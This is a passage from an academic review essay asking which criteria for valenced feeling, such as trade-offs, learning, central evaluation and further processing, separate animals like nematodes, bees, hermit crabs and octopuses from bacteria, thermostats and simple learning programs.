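Here *k* and *h* are the strengths of the two sets of wires, and a positive result turns the cart left. If a hot lamp on the left makes the difference in light 3 and the difference in heat 2, and *k* and *h* are both 1, the result is +1 and the cart turns towards the lamp. If the lamp is equally bright but hotter, so that the difference in heat is 4, the result is −1 and the cart turns away. The brighter the lamp, the hotter it can be before the cart turns away.

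So the requirement excludes the ordinary thermostat and little else. Even a heating controller passes by letting the room get slightly colder as electricity becomes more expensive. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* applies a rule that fits these cases. If an artificial system can implement a mechanism and there is no independent evidence that the system feels, the mechanism is evidence of information processing or control, but not sufficient evidence of feeling. The review adds that the same function might still be necessary for feeling in an animal.

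### Seven mechanisms behind a trade-off

Brown and Birch accept that trade-offs alone are not strong evidence of sentience. They argue that researchers should ask how a creature makes the trade-off, and they list seven possible mechanisms, four of which involve feeling.

| Mechanism | How it settles the conflict | Feeling? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | The animal considers its feelings, along with other information, in an explicit decision | Yes |
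| Automatic affective competition | The animal feels, imagines or remembers several good and bad things at once, and their strengths on a common scale determine what it does | Yes |
| Attention capture | Motives compete before they reach consciousness, and the winner is the only one that the animal feels | Yes |
| Affectively learned habits | Past feelings trained a habit, which may now run without feeling | Yes, while learning |
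| Unconscious capture | Unfelt states suppress one another | No |
| Unconsciously learned habits | An unfelt reward signal trained a habit | No |
| Fixed decision rule | Evolution shaped an inflexible response to particular cues | No |

The wasp follows a fixed decision rule, and hunger in *C. elegans* is Brown and Birch's example of unconscious capture. The learning program fits unconsciously learned habits, if it is unconscious. The program with one subtraction is harder to place because it compares goods and harms on a common scale, as automatic affective competition does, but there is no reason to think it feels them. The list contains no unfelt version of that mechanism. Brown and Birch say their list is incomplete, but this omission matters because Cabanac's smooth surfaces fit the unfelt version as well as the felt one.

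Brown and Birch suggest ways to tell the mechanisms apart. If a harm captures an animal's attention, it should also interfere with a demanding task the animal is doing. The rate at which an animal exchanges one good for another may also vary with the circumstances. For instance, a bee standing on a hot feeder might need more sugar to stay than to choose that feeder from memory, if present pain holds attention more strongly than remembered pain. A program with a single subtraction would use the same exchange rate each time. Brown and Birch warn against treating the bee example as a general prediction, since people sometimes accept more pain now to avoid dreading a smaller pain later.

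Knowledge of the nervous system can help too. In the worm, individual neurons suppress one another. In insects, there is evidence of a more elaborate mechanism, in which central states with positive valence reduce the processing of harmful stimuli.

On their view, a trade-off is most informative when it has these features:

- The animal connects value with a representation of things in the world, such as a shell or a feeder, and does not merely react to the chemical or the heat that reaches it.
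- It combines information from several senses, or from different times.
- The trade-off interacts with attention and memory.
- A fast, central process takes over from slower or more local ones, and does so more completely as the stimulus becomes more intense.

Brown and Birch find some, but not all, of these features in the trade-offs of rats, iguanas, fishes, hermit crabs and bees, so these trade-offs provide some evidence of sentience. They find none in the trade-offs of nematodes. Hermit crabs seem to weigh a shock against an overall assessment of their shell, based on sight, touch and memory, and they can assess unfamiliar kinds of shell. Bees associate heat and sugar with arbitrary colours and with places. Nematodes are attracted to the smell of diacetyl in itself, and nothing suggests that they represent the food it usually indicates.

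This is a sensible way to rank the evidence, but "none" seems too strong for the worm. Its choice depends on both a smell and the detection of fructose, and earlier harm and hunger alter the outcome. On a plain reading, that is integration across senses and time. Brown and Birch would answer that hunger and past harm only adjust the sensitivity of certain neurons, and are not part of a representation of how the worm is doing. This is reasonable, but it makes the contrast between worm and crab depend mostly on the first feature. A worm, a bacterium and a Braitenberg cart all combine signals, and the crab seems to differ in combining them into an assessment of an object. Brown and Birch also mention evidence that *C. elegans* can learn its way around a simple maze using several senses. If that result holds up, even this contrast will be less sharp.

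### When pain gets in the way of weighing

Cabanac's theory implies that feeling helps an animal to weigh its options. In a 2022 commentary on decapods, Simon Brown suggests instead that pain may take up an animal's attention and keep it from noticing its other needs, which would make a real trade-off harder. He doubts that even people have a common currency based on how things feel.

Someone who stubs a toe on the way to an appointment does not obviously weigh the unpleasantness against being late. The pain may just make them forget the appointment for a moment. A patient considering an operation will probably think more clearly about its risks if the problem shows up only on a scan than if it hurts. Experiments provide limited support for this. People in pain are worse at telling high tones from low ones and at judging whether a letter on a screen matches the one shown two letters earlier.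 They also take more risks, prefer immediate rewards to later ones, and give too much weight to ending their present pain compared with future pain.

These findings do not show that pain prevents every kind of trade-off. Brown and Birch distinguish careful deliberation from an older way of deciding, in which feelings drive behavior directly. Pain might disrupt deliberation but be essential to the older process. For example, worsening cold could drive a rat away from a sweet drink more and more urgently without any deliberation. Several feelings might also compete on a common scale, but a distorted one, because the most intense feeling partly suppresses the others.

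In an extreme case the distortion would eliminate the trade-off. Suppose the feeder program ignores sugar whenever heat exceeds 5. At a heat of 6 it leaves the hot feeder whether the sugar there is 10 units or 1,000. An animal in agony might behave the same way, because the pain stops it from weighing anything else, but an observer who saw only that behaviour would call it a reflex.

A graded trade-off is therefore a poor requirement for every state that has valence, since it might exclude the worst pains. In the early experiments on shock and eating, rats that stopped eating at a certain level of shock would have failed a test for smooth weighing, although rats in Cabanac's tunnel passed one. Some pleasures also don't compete with another goal. An animal basking in the sun with no other need may enjoy the warmth without giving up anything for it.

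One could require only that the creature be able to make trade-offs in some circumstances, just as one could require an ability to learn without requiring that each pleasure be learned. The rat in agony and the basking animal would then still count as having valenced states, but so would *E. coli*, the slime mould, the worm, vehicle 3c and the program that subtracts heat from sugar.

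## Requiring a central evaluation that guides further processing

A hermit crab, a nematode and a program that subtracts a heat value from a sugar value can all make much the same trade-off, so telling them apart requires looking at what produces the choice. Brown and Birch do this by giving more weight to trade-offs that a fast, central process resolves. Some philosophers and biologists base the requirement entirely on the internal state. One proposal requires information from the senses and the body to come together in a single model of the animal and its surroundings. Another requires an evaluation to feed into a decision instead of controlling the muscles directly.

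### A model of the moving animal

In *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argue that insects have subjective experience, by which they mean the most basic form of consciousness. The argument runs:

1. In vertebrates, connected structures in the midbrain build a simulation of the animal's own moving body in space, and this is enough for subjective experience.
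2. Structures in the insect brain do the same job.
3. Therefore insects also have the capacity for subjective experience.

For the first step, Klein and Barron (2016) rely especially on the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, who drew on studies of anaesthesia, vegetative states, developmental disorders and brain damage. Damage to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can greatly change what a person experiences, but damage to deeper structures is more likely to end experience altogether. In *Insect consciousness*, a reply to critics, Klein and Barron (2016) therefore separate the capacity to experience anything from the contents of experience, which in people depend heavily on the cortex. Several of those critics think the capacity also requires the cortex. If they are right, the argument already fails for people, before it is extended to insects.

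Moving animals need such a simulation because their own movements change what they sense. Suppose a fly turns left at 100 degrees a second. A stationary flower will drift right across its view at the same speed. If something else drifts right at 130 degrees a second, it must be moving by itself at 30. Insects make this correction with a copy of the command to turn, which the brain uses to predict how the image will shift and cancel that shift.

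Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, add an account of how such a model acquires values. Insects have two brain regions that combine several senses. The central complex keeps track of the insect's heading, even when it briefly loses sight of its landmark. The mushroom bodies store what the insect has learned about the value of things. Hunger affects the mushroom bodies, so flies find food-related cues attractive only when they need food. The output of the mushroom bodies influences whether the central complex steers the insect towards or away from an object. The insect therefore combines the object's location, its learned value and the state of its own body before it turns. Klein and Barron think this gives the insect a view of the world "from here", in which things attract or repel the animal at the centre.

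*E. coli* has nothing like this. Klein and Barron remark that climbing a chemical gradient may need little correction for self-motion, whereas image-forming eyes are useless without it. They also doubt that slime moulds or pea plants have such a model.

It is less certain whether insects have a central evaluation. Cruse and Schilling (2016), in *No proof for subjective experience in insects*, question whether an insect needs an integrated model of space and time to navigate. The biologist Shelley Adamo reports that insects process signals of harm largely in parallel in the mushroom bodies and the central complex, with little evidence of a coordinated network like the one behind human pain. The two regions could still cooperate to steer towards food, since an animal might combine what it knows about flowers in one model but deal with injuries piecemeal.

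An animal might also experience the world from a point of view without liking or disliking any of it. Lamey points out that the 2016 case concerns the capacity for any experience at all, and asks whether a conscious creature that could not feel pain would have moral standing. The 2025 theory partly closes this gap between experience and valence by building value into the model.

### Why the nematode falls short

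Klein and Barron accept insects and exclude nematodes, but not because a nematode's neurons are scattered. Animal Ethics' *An illustrated physiology of nervous systems in invertebrates* explains that three quarters of them lie in clusters near the front of the body, so the worm is anatomically highly centralized. Its trade-offs also show that it can combine information about a smell with information about a threat.

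The objection concerns how the worm combines them. According to Klein and Barron, its drives mostly run in parallel and inhibit one another, and the worm never translates them into a common framework. They add that weighing drives in parallel amounts to adding them up, which is no use for some decisions. For example, an animal that needs both food and water might have to choose between three places:

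| Place | Food | Water |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

Suppose an animal must choose between three places. A scores 10 for food and 0 for water, B scores 0 for food and 10 for water, and C scores 4 for each. If the animal needs both to survive, it should go to C. But no weighted sum gives C the highest total. If food has a weight of *w* and water 1 − *w*, the totals for A, B and C are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4, and at least one of the first two is always 5 or more. The animal would go to C if it judged each place by the need that place served worst, because it would then compare 0, 0 and 4. To do that, it has to keep the values for food and water separate until it compares the places.

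Klein and Barron think that an insect's brain estimates several values for each action, not one. An overview of the field, *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, describes their model as providing a common currency for comparing actions. That is a little misleading, because the values share a framework but not a single scale. If Klein and Barron are right, a test that required one number for overall value might exclude the animals with the most sophisticated evaluations.

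The case against the worm is weaker than the example suggests. Hunger changes how strongly the worm's circuit responds to a barrier, so if hunger counts as an input, the circuit does more than add its inputs. But at any given level of hunger, the circuit may still compute a weighted sum, and the worm may fail to choose the compromise.

A computer could easily find the compromise. It would store the six numbers in the table, take the smaller one in each row, and choose the row where that number was largest. Klein and Barron would not call this program conscious. They also exclude room-cleaning robots, even though one can describe such a robot as moving about, locating itself and mapping its surroundings. They say a system must solve these problems in the right way, through a transformation they call π, which nobody has yet identified. They leave open whether any machine carries it out. This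 may well be the right attitude to an unfinished theory, but until someone specifies π, the theory cannot show why the bee passes and the robot fails.

### One signal in a bacterium, eight arms in an octopus

Without the spatial model, the only remaining requirement is a central evaluation that combines information from several sources and guides the whole system. *E. coli* meets this requirement surprisingly well. In 1973 Tsang, Macnab and Koshland reported that attractants and repellents act on the cell through a common mechanism. Bechtel and Bich describe how all five types of receptor feed into the same pathway, and how one of them also responds to the cell's energy supply. The level of CheY-P thus reflects both external conditions and the cell's internal state, and it determines how the whole cell swims.

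CheY-P guides how a bacterium swims, but most of what the cell does is not organised this way. Robinson and colleagues write that most of its sensory pathways were found to work independently, with no common decision process, although biologists once thought they might form an information-processing network. Many are simple two-step relays, in which a sensor passes a phosphate group to a protein that switches genes on or off.

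An opponent could exclude *E. coli* by requiring a central evaluation that guides all of an organism's processes, but this would exclude people too. Bechtel and Bich argue that control in living things is typically "heterarchical", meaning that several controllers can act on the same process without one at the top. A human pancreas, for example, releases insulin after a meal whether or not the meal was pleasant. If the central evaluation only has to guide the movement of the whole body, both people and *E. coli* meet the requirement.

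Søvik and Perry (2016) instead require a central nervous system that integrates the senses with movement. This excludes bacteria and machines, as well as jellyfish and corals, which have no central nervous system. But the reason for requiring one was that it integrates information. CheY-P does some of that in bacteria, without neurons, so a defender of the requirement has to explain what neurons add.

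A rule that all evaluation must pass through one centre would make it doubtful that octopuses qualify, although cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses and squid) were, as Mather and Carere note, the first invertebrates whose sentience scientists recognised. An octopus's central brain contains about 45 million cells, according to Animal Ethics' *Invertebrate sentience*, but most of its roughly 500 million neurons are elsewhere, chiefly in its arms. A severed arm can still pull back from something harmful.

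A better test would be whether a local event can change the state of the whole animal. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* suggests checking how far a signal spreads, how long it acts and whether it changes later behaviour. An octopus with an injured arm does well by these measures. It guards the wound and afterwards prefers places it associates with relief, so an injury to one arm affects where the whole animal goes. The brain can also direct an arm using information that the arm lacks. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues reported that octopuses learned to guide a single arm through a transparent maze to food they could see. Under this test, it does not matter that the arms also evaluate things locally.

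According to the review, a widely spreading signal is not in itself a mark of consciousness, since engineers have used similar signals to help artificial networks learn. Simple programs show that the same is true of centralization. The feeder program evaluates options only by giving each one a score, so its evaluation could hardly be more central. In Braitenberg's vehicle 3c, by contrast, light and heat signals meet separately at each wheel, and nothing inside the cart compares the two sides. If an engineer routed all the wires through a chip that worked out the difference and then set both wheels, the cart would gain a centre but drive exactly as before.

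### Butlin's three conditions

Centralization concerns where information comes together, not what makes a state positive or negative. Butlin has proposed three tentative conditions that address this more directly. Besides being conscious, a valenced experience must have:

- a target: it picks out an action, a situation or a stimulus that is present or imagined;
- an evaluative effect: it motivates a response that implies a positive or negative stance towards the target, perhaps by causing the system to learn;
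- a further use: it does not cause action directly, but serves as an input to further cognition.

Butlin puts a question mark after the last of these. He illustrates the evaluative effect as follows.

| Target | Example | Positive response | Negative response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Touching a bruise | Continue or repeat it | Stop or refrain from it |
| Situation | Seeing a beautiful view | Pursue it | Avoid it |
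| Stimulus | A rearing cobra | Approach it | Withdraw from it |

Not every effect on behaviour qualifies. Backing away from a cobra is a stance towards the cobra, but in Butlin's contrasting case, an animal that turns left at a junction because of past conditioning takes no stance towards the junction, even though reaching it causes the turn. This distinction helps with Klein's vehicle that circles a lamp at a distance. Circling is neither approaching nor withdrawing, so there is a reason to treat approach and avoidance as special, though someone could still say that the vehicle is pursuing a certain distance from the lamp.

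Butlin's conditions are also neutral in a dispute about the content of valence. Evaluativists think an unpleasant state represents its target as bad, while imperativists think it is more like the command "less of this!"

On a generous reading, a thermostat meets the first two conditions. The bend of its metal strip depends on the present temperature, and when the room is cold, the bend triggers a response that ends the cold. But the strip closes the circuit itself, so no further process uses its state. The Braitenberg vehicles approach a lamp or withdraw from it, and their signals also drive the motors directly. They also lack any temporary state that could constitute a stance towards the lamp.

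*E. coli* fits the first row of the table rather well. Its target would be the present run, which a low level of CheY-P prolongs and a high level cuts short. The bacterium fails only the further-use condition, because CheY-P acts directly on the motors. Butlin is less sure of this condition than of the others, but it is the one that excludes the original counterexamples.

### How much processing is enough?

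The condition has independent support. *On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) describes a person meeting a grizzly bear. The brain appraises the bear as dangerous, which produces an urge to run and, separately, an unpleasant feeling. The urge activates the muscles unless the person suppresses it. The feeling works indirectly, by affecting decisions, attention and what the person learns about bears. If this is right, a signal that only drives a motor resembles the urge more than the feeling.

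Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, argue that pleasant and unpleasant states carry much more information about behaviour than about the world, and arise closer to the production of behaviour than to the intake of sensory information. Such a state could still be an input to a decision, so the argument does not contradict Butlin, but it makes a sharp boundary between feeling bad and being moved to act seem less natural.

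The larger difficulty is that there is no agreed minimum for what counts as "further cognition". In *E. coli*, the enzyme CheA acts on CheY, which controls the motors, and on CheB, which adjusts the receptors for the next comparison. The cell's evaluation therefore affects later processing as well as movement, though hardly anyone would call that processing cognition.

A slightly better thermostat is a harder case for this requirement. Suppose a controller has to warm a house by seven in the morning. For each possible starting time, it predicts the temperature at seven, then assigns 2 penalty points for every degree below 20°C and 2 for every hour of heating.

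| Start | Predicted temperature | Penalty for cold | Cost of heating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 a.m. | 20°C | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 a.m. | 19.5°C | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 a.m. | 17°C | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The controller starts at six because that option has the lowest total. Its penalty for cold targets an imagined situation, makes the controller less likely to bring that situation about, and feeds into a comparison instead of directly switching on the boiler. The controller therefore meets all three conditions, unless "cognition" means more than prediction and comparison. Butlin himself concludes that the theory needs a fuller account of what a valenced state must do.

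### Rewards, action values and board positions

Butlin's verdicts on learning programs depart from the usual assumption that reward is the machine's pleasure. He considers a feedforward network that learns by reinforcement. The network receives an input and produces an action. The training procedure uses the reward only afterwards, to adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The reward doesn't affect how the network processed that input, so at no point during the processing did the network evaluate the input in light of the reward.

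This verdict assumes that any experience would have to arise while a signal is passing through the network. It counts against Tomasik's suggestion that the reward in a simple learning program is the counterpart of pleasure, but only if the network is the whole system and the reward is part of its environment. If the system also includes the training procedure, something in it does respond to the reward, by changing future behaviour. Butlin allows that a valenced state may work by causing learning, so someone who includes the training procedure in the system can resist his conclusion.

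A network can also receive rewards as input. In algorithm distillation, a network uses a running record of observations, actions and rewards to choose its next action. It can connect a reward with an earlier action and change its behaviour without any change to its weights. Butlin's argument does not rule out valence here, because the reward affects the processing itself.

The Atari-playing DQN outputs a value for each available action, and the program normally takes the action with the highest value. Butlin thinks these values are more like feelings of motivation than like pleasure or displeasure, because they come at the end of the evaluation and do not feed into further evaluation. The same reasoning would exclude the two-button program, whose stored values go straight to a rule that picks the larger one. A critic could call picking the larger value further processing, but then almost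 any system with two options would meet the condition.

Butlin looks more favourably on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. One of its networks, the value network, estimates how likely the player is to win from a given board position. The program simulates positions that a move might lead to and uses the estimates to decide which moves to explore and play. For example, if it simply averages the estimates, a move leading to positions rated 0.7 and 0.5 scores 0.6, and a move leading to positions rated 0.6 and 0.2 scores 0.4. Each estimate concerns a simulated position, makes the program more or less likely to pursue it, and feeds into a longer search. The network makes these estimates during play, without receiving rewards or learning.

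Both networks produce numbers that represent how promising something is, but the value network is a candidate for valence on Butlin's conditions and the DQN's outputs are not, because the rest of each program uses the numbers differently. If an engineer added a planner that treated the DQN's outputs as one consideration among several, those outputs might also become candidates, without any change to the network that produced them. This result is awkward for anyone who thinks valence depends on the state alone, but not for functionalists, who expect a state's role to depend on its surroundings.

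### The calm chess player and the painkiller

AlphaGo's value network closely resembles an example Williams uses to argue against inferring valence from value. A cool-headed chess player can follow how well a game is going without feeling much pleasure or displeasure, and a bored participant in an economics experiment can track sums of money. Human brains also seem to use scales of value to allocate attention and form habits. Williams therefore treats a common currency as only a weak marker of valence, even when there is good evidence that an internal scale drives choices rather than just summarizing them.

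If he is right, Butlin's conditions are still too broad. The chess player's judgement that a position is bad picks out an imagined situation, discourages moves that lead to it and feeds into further thought. Butlin could reply that something else, such as the kind of cognition the judgement enters, prevents it from being valenced, but his three conditions include no such requirement.

Williams suggests several features that could make the difference. One is that valence also motivates actions aimed at the experience itself. Someone with a headache may take a painkiller, which eases the pain without treating its cause. Someone who enjoys the buzz of one beer may order another to prolong it. The chess player has no similar reason to take a pill that would make a losing position seem better.

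Williams proposes testing for this in language models by offering a model three buttons whose effects it does not know. One raises the internal activity that researchers suspect encodes valence, one lowers it, and one does nothing. If the activity functions as valence, the model should learn to keep pressing the button that raises it, and should press it more when the activity starts low, just as animals seek painkillers more when they are in greater pain.

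A small learning program could show the same pattern. Suppose that severe damage gives it a reward of −5 at each step and mild damage gives −1. A "painkiller" button cancels this penalty without repairing the damage, but pressing it subtracts 2 points. Pressing therefore yields −2 instead of −5 when the damage is severe, and −2 instead of −1 when it is mild, so the program learns to press the button only when the damage is severe. It passes the behavioural test, although by Butlin's reasoning its reward need not be a valenced state. Williams's own design is harder to pass this way because it changes the suspected state directly and does not use rewards to train the model.

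Other features on Williams's list concern how valence affects the rest of the mind. People and animals in a bad mood attend more to threats, recall more bad events, react more strongly to losing a reward, and interpret ambiguous signs pessimistically. To test for this pessimism, experimenters train an animal to approach one cue for a reward and to stay away from another to avoid a punishment, then present a cue halfway between the two. Animals in a negative state are often more likely to stay away. Such biases are good evidence that a state guides further processing, but they mainly concern lasting moods, and a brief pain might not produce them. A programmer could also imitate the pessimistic bias by adding a "mood" number to the expected value of every cue.

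Finally, Williams holds that a pleasure or pain must belong to its subject. Being in pain differs from noticing that a friend is in pain or playing the part of someone in pain. This requirement poses a serious problem for a system that represents many people's emotions, but it does little to exclude a thermostat, which cannot confuse its own states with anyone else's.

### Which animals would pass

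Mammals and birds do well on most of these tests. In 2000 Danbury and colleagues reported that lame chickens chose more of a feed containing a painkiller than healthy ones did, and that the lamest birds took the most. Researchers have found that mood affects attention in macaques, starlings, sheep and cattle. The octopus's preference for places associated with relief is similar evidence, because relief changes how the animal is doing without healing the wound.

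Insects probably meet Butlin's conditions. The value that a fly or bee has learned to attach to an odour depends on hunger and affects steering by way of another brain region, so it is an input to a further process. But honeybees did not pass the painkiller test when Groening and colleagues offered them sugar solution with and without morphine in 2017. Bees that had lost the end of a leg drank more of both than uninjured bees did, but their preference for the morphine was no stronger. This might mean that their injuries did not hurt, or that morphine does not relieve pain in bees.

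Whether simpler animals have valence on this proposal depends on what counts as further use. In *C. elegans*, the signals for smell and danger meet only a step or two before the worm turns, which leaves little room for further processing to use the result. Carruthers attributes valence to every creature capable of evaluative learning, including snails, because he thinks learning is one of valence's main functions. On his view, a snail can have valence without mapping its surroundings or making elaborate decisions. Requiring planning would exclude snails, and perhaps many fishes and insects too.

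Requiring the experience-directed acts would exclude some human beings who presumably feel pain. A newborn with colic cannot look for a painkiller, and an adult who has never heard of painkillers may not know that one could dull a toothache while leaving the tooth as it is. Severe pain is a harder case for the condition of further use, because it can leave a person unable to plan or deliberate. But it still draws attention and affects what the person later avoids, so a defender can say that it guides further processing, provided that such guidance does not require calm decision-making.

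## Whether any restriction excludes the simple systems and keeps the animals

None of the requirements clearly excludes every simple system and keeps every animal.

| System | Alive | Flexible | Learning | Trade-offs | Central evaluation | Further processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Braitenberg vehicle | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| *E. coli* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
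| Slime mould | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Simple reinforcement-learning agent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Isolated spinal cord | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| *C. elegans* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Bumblebee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Probably |
| Hermit crab | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably | Probably |
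| Newborn mammal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Probably | Unknown |

In the table, "learning" means classical or instrumental conditioning. A central evaluation combines several sources of information and guides the movement of the whole system. The last column is Butlin's condition that an evaluation must be an input to further processing. The vehicle is 3c, which has four kinds of sensor. The learning agent is a two-button program that also registers whether a lamp is on and gets sugar minus heat as its reward. The table has no column for consciousness because researchers hope the other features will help them detect it.

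Several of the disputed entries depend on definitions. An isolated spinal cord is living tissue but not a self-sustaining organism. *E. coli*'s evaluation feeds into further processing only if adjusting its receptors counts as further processing, and the learning agent's does so only if picking the larger of two stored numbers counts.

In *C. elegans*, the signals for smell and danger do come together before the worm turns, but the system is crude. Brown and Birch report that the worm has only 12 pairs of neurons for detecting chemicals, so one smell can interfere with another and make its choices inconsistent. The researchers who discovered this inconsistency add that all animals choose inconsistently at times. The bumblebee's disputed entry reflects Adamo's doubts about whether insects process injuries centrally. The evidence is a little better for crabs, which belong to the decapods, as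 do lobsters. In *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*, Elwood (2021) reviewed experiments and concluded that decapods' responses clearly involve central processing. He considers pain in these animals a distinct possibility but not proven.

Few people doubt that newborn mammals have feelings, yet two of their entries are unknown. Trade-off experiments usually require an animal to travel to its food, which a newborn rat or human cannot do. The unknown entries reflect this limitation of the experiments and are no reason to doubt that newborns feel.

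A criterion can also combine requirements. Requiring life excludes the machines, requiring learning excludes *E. coli*, and requiring central evaluation excludes the spinal cord. The hermit crab and the newborn probably meet all three requirements, and so does the bumblebee if Adamo is wrong. The slime mould and the nematode remain uncertain. This combination gives nearly the verdicts most people want, but someone could have chosen it for that reason.

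### When a simple system passes a test

If an isolated spinal cord passes a test for feeling, either the test is unreliable or the cord feels something. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, prefer the first explanation and base a method on it. Their subject is whether fish feel pain, and they want researchers to stop relying on responses that do not require feeling. To identify these, they collect evidence of what four kinds of subject can do, each of which they presume to feel nothing:

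- Plants and protozoa, on the assumption that feeling requires a nervous system.
- Spinal cords disconnected from the brain, on the assumption that an animal with a brain needs it in order to feel.
- Decerebrate mammals and birds, which have lost the cerebral hemispheres and some deeper structures, on the assumption that animals that evolved these parts need them in order to feel.
- Human beings who are asleep, under anaesthetic or unaware of a particular stimulus, on the assumption that their reports of noticing nothing are accurate.

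Mason and Lavery call these S.P.U.D. subjects, after the groups' initials. Anything they can do is a "red herring", because a fish could also do it without feeling anything.

Some of the misleading behaviors look strikingly emotional. Decerebrate rats react to a harmful stimulus by crying out, licking or biting the injured spot, and attacking, but they resume grooming as soon as it stops. They take more sugar when hungry, and morphine weakens their reflexes. Decerebrate animals can also learn. Cats slowly learned that one tone predicted a shock and another did not, and then learned the reverse. Guinea pigs learned to connect a signal with an outcome that came after a gap, as sleeping people also can. Pigeons learned to peck a key when a light signaled that pecking would bring food.

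This method rules out the approach–avoidance criterion, since even plant stems grow towards light and away from shade. It also rules out flexibility and conditioning as criteria. If we apply it to the slime mould, which has no nervous system but weighs rich food against harmful light, it rules out simple trade-offs too.

A few abilities remain candidates because no S.P.U.D. subject has convincingly shown them. One is operant learning in the strict sense of acquiring an entirely new action because of its results. Decerebrate rats in a tank of water did not learn to climb onto a platform, whereas rats that had lost only the cortex did. Another is working memory. People with blindsight, who cannot consciously see part of their surroundings because of brain damage, can still reach around an obstacle there, but they fail if they have to wait two seconds between being shown the obstacle and reaching.

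Mason and Lavery also see promise in asking animals to report their own states. In one experiment, researchers trained rats to press a particular lever when given a drug that causes anxiety. The rats later pressed the same lever after exposure to a cat, as if reporting a similar state. Since people can guess correctly 60 or 70% of the time without awareness, Mason and Lavery suggest requiring more than 90% accuracy, penalizing wrong answers, and letting the animal decline to answer.

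The obvious objection is that the method presumes which systems feel nothing. Reber and his colleagues, who think every cell feels, would treat learning in a protozoan as evidence of feeling, not as a reason to discard the test. Mason and Lavery concede that nobody can be certain that S.P.U.D. subjects feel nothing, and that it is nearly as hard to show that sentience is absent as to show that it is present. Their assumption that decerebrate mammals feel nothing is especially open to challenge. If Klein and Barron are right that the midbrain is enough for experience, a decerebrate rat with much of its midbrain intact might be in pain when it licks a wound.

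Some of the evidence is also weak. Mason and Lavery count Gelber's paramecia as showing conditioned approach, although leftover bacteria might explain that result. They also cite a finding that pea seedlings learned to grow towards a breeze that predicted light, but acknowledge that a later study failed to replicate it.

A surprising pass may discredit the test or reveal feeling, depending on how confident one was about each beforehand. Suppose a researcher is 80% confident that a test is good, meaning that all and only systems with feelings pass it. If the test is bad, every system passes. Before testing, the researcher gives the spinal cord a 1% chance of feeling and the nematode a 30% chance. If the test's quality is independent of whether each system feels, the probabilities after a pass are as follows:

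| System that passes | Chance that it feels, before | Chance that it feels, after | Chance that the test is good, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| Nematode | 30% | 68% | 55% |

The cord would pass a good test only if it could feel, and the chance that the test is good and the cord feels is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. The chance that the test is bad is 0.2, which is 25 times as high, so the cord's pass is mostly evidence against the test. The nematode's pass lowers confidence in the test somewhat, but raises the probability that the worm feels by much more. If a second system with a 1% chance of feeling also passed the cord's test, confidence in that test would fall to about 0.04%.

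In *Assessing tests of animal consciousness*, Dung (2022) similarly defends the method. He argues that it is most credible when several kinds of S.P.U.D. subject pass the same test. He assumes that these subjects are unconscious, but accepts that evidence could overturn this assumption. If one kind passed many tests that the others failed, researchers should begin to doubt that it was unconscious.

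Dung also argues from human cases, which requires no assumption about plants or paramecia. The usual reason for inferring feeling from an animal's behaviour is that it is simpler to suppose the behaviour has the same cause in animals as in people. But if people sometimes produce the behaviour unconsciously, it already has two possible causes, and the conscious one is no longer the simpler explanation for the animal. This argument is the strongest part of the case for discarding red herrings, although it depends on people accurately reporting a lack of feeling.

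Experiments on people could therefore help settle whether operant learning requires feeling. Mason and Lavery propose giving people a lever, a button and a switch with almost no instructions. One control would produce a reward too faint or brief to notice, another an equally unnoticeable punishment, and the third nothing. If people came to prefer the rewarding control, operant learning would be another response that does not show feeling. If they did not, operant learning might require felt rewards, or the unnoticeable reward might have been too weak to produce learning.

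A better design would use a task in which conscious and unconscious processing produce opposite results, as in a vision experiment that Dung describes. Monkeys and people had to look at a target that always appeared on the opposite side of a screen from a cue. When the cue lasted 250 milliseconds, they learned to use it and found the target faster. When it lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds, too briefly for the people to notice, it slowed both species down. The monkeys therefore showed the human patterns for both conscious and unconscious perception.

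No one seems to have done anything comparable for trade-offs. Brown and Birch list this among the missing evidence, since it is unclear whether anyone has investigated whether people or other animals trade off one motive against another just as well without conscious experience. Such a study would need a reward or harm that affects people's choices without being felt. Psychologists have no reliable way to distinguish felt from unfelt affect, and they disagree about whether unfelt affect exists.

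### Agents that their designers built to pass

A different problem arises when an engineer sets out to build a machine that passes such a test. In a straw poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu on non-human consciousness, participants chose hedonic place preference as the single test that provides the most compelling evidence that a non-human agent is conscious. In this test, experimenters give an animal a drug such as cocaine in a particular place and see whether it later prefers to be there, as zebrafish do. Natural selection did not prepare zebrafish to seek cocaine, which does not nourish them, so the intuitive explanation is that they like how it feels.

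Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, argue that a simple program would behave the same way. Their agent lives in a virtual world and must keep three needs satisfied. It receives only limited signals about its simulated body and surroundings, and has to infer its real condition from them. At each step it estimates which need is most urgent and which course of action is most likely to meet it, and it adjusts its confidence as new signals arrive.

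Suppose certain signals have reliably meant that an agent's need was about to be met, and the agent then finds a place where the same signals occur but the need goes unmet. Solms and colleagues predict that it would keep returning there because it would mistakenly infer that it was getting what it needed. They give this explanation under the heading "Interpretation of putative results", but report no trial in which the agent behaved this way.

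The prediction is quite plausible, because even the two-button program could show such a preference. Suppose the left button produces a sweet signal that the program counts as a reward, while the right button produces nothing. The program will come to favour the left button even though pressing it supplies no energy.

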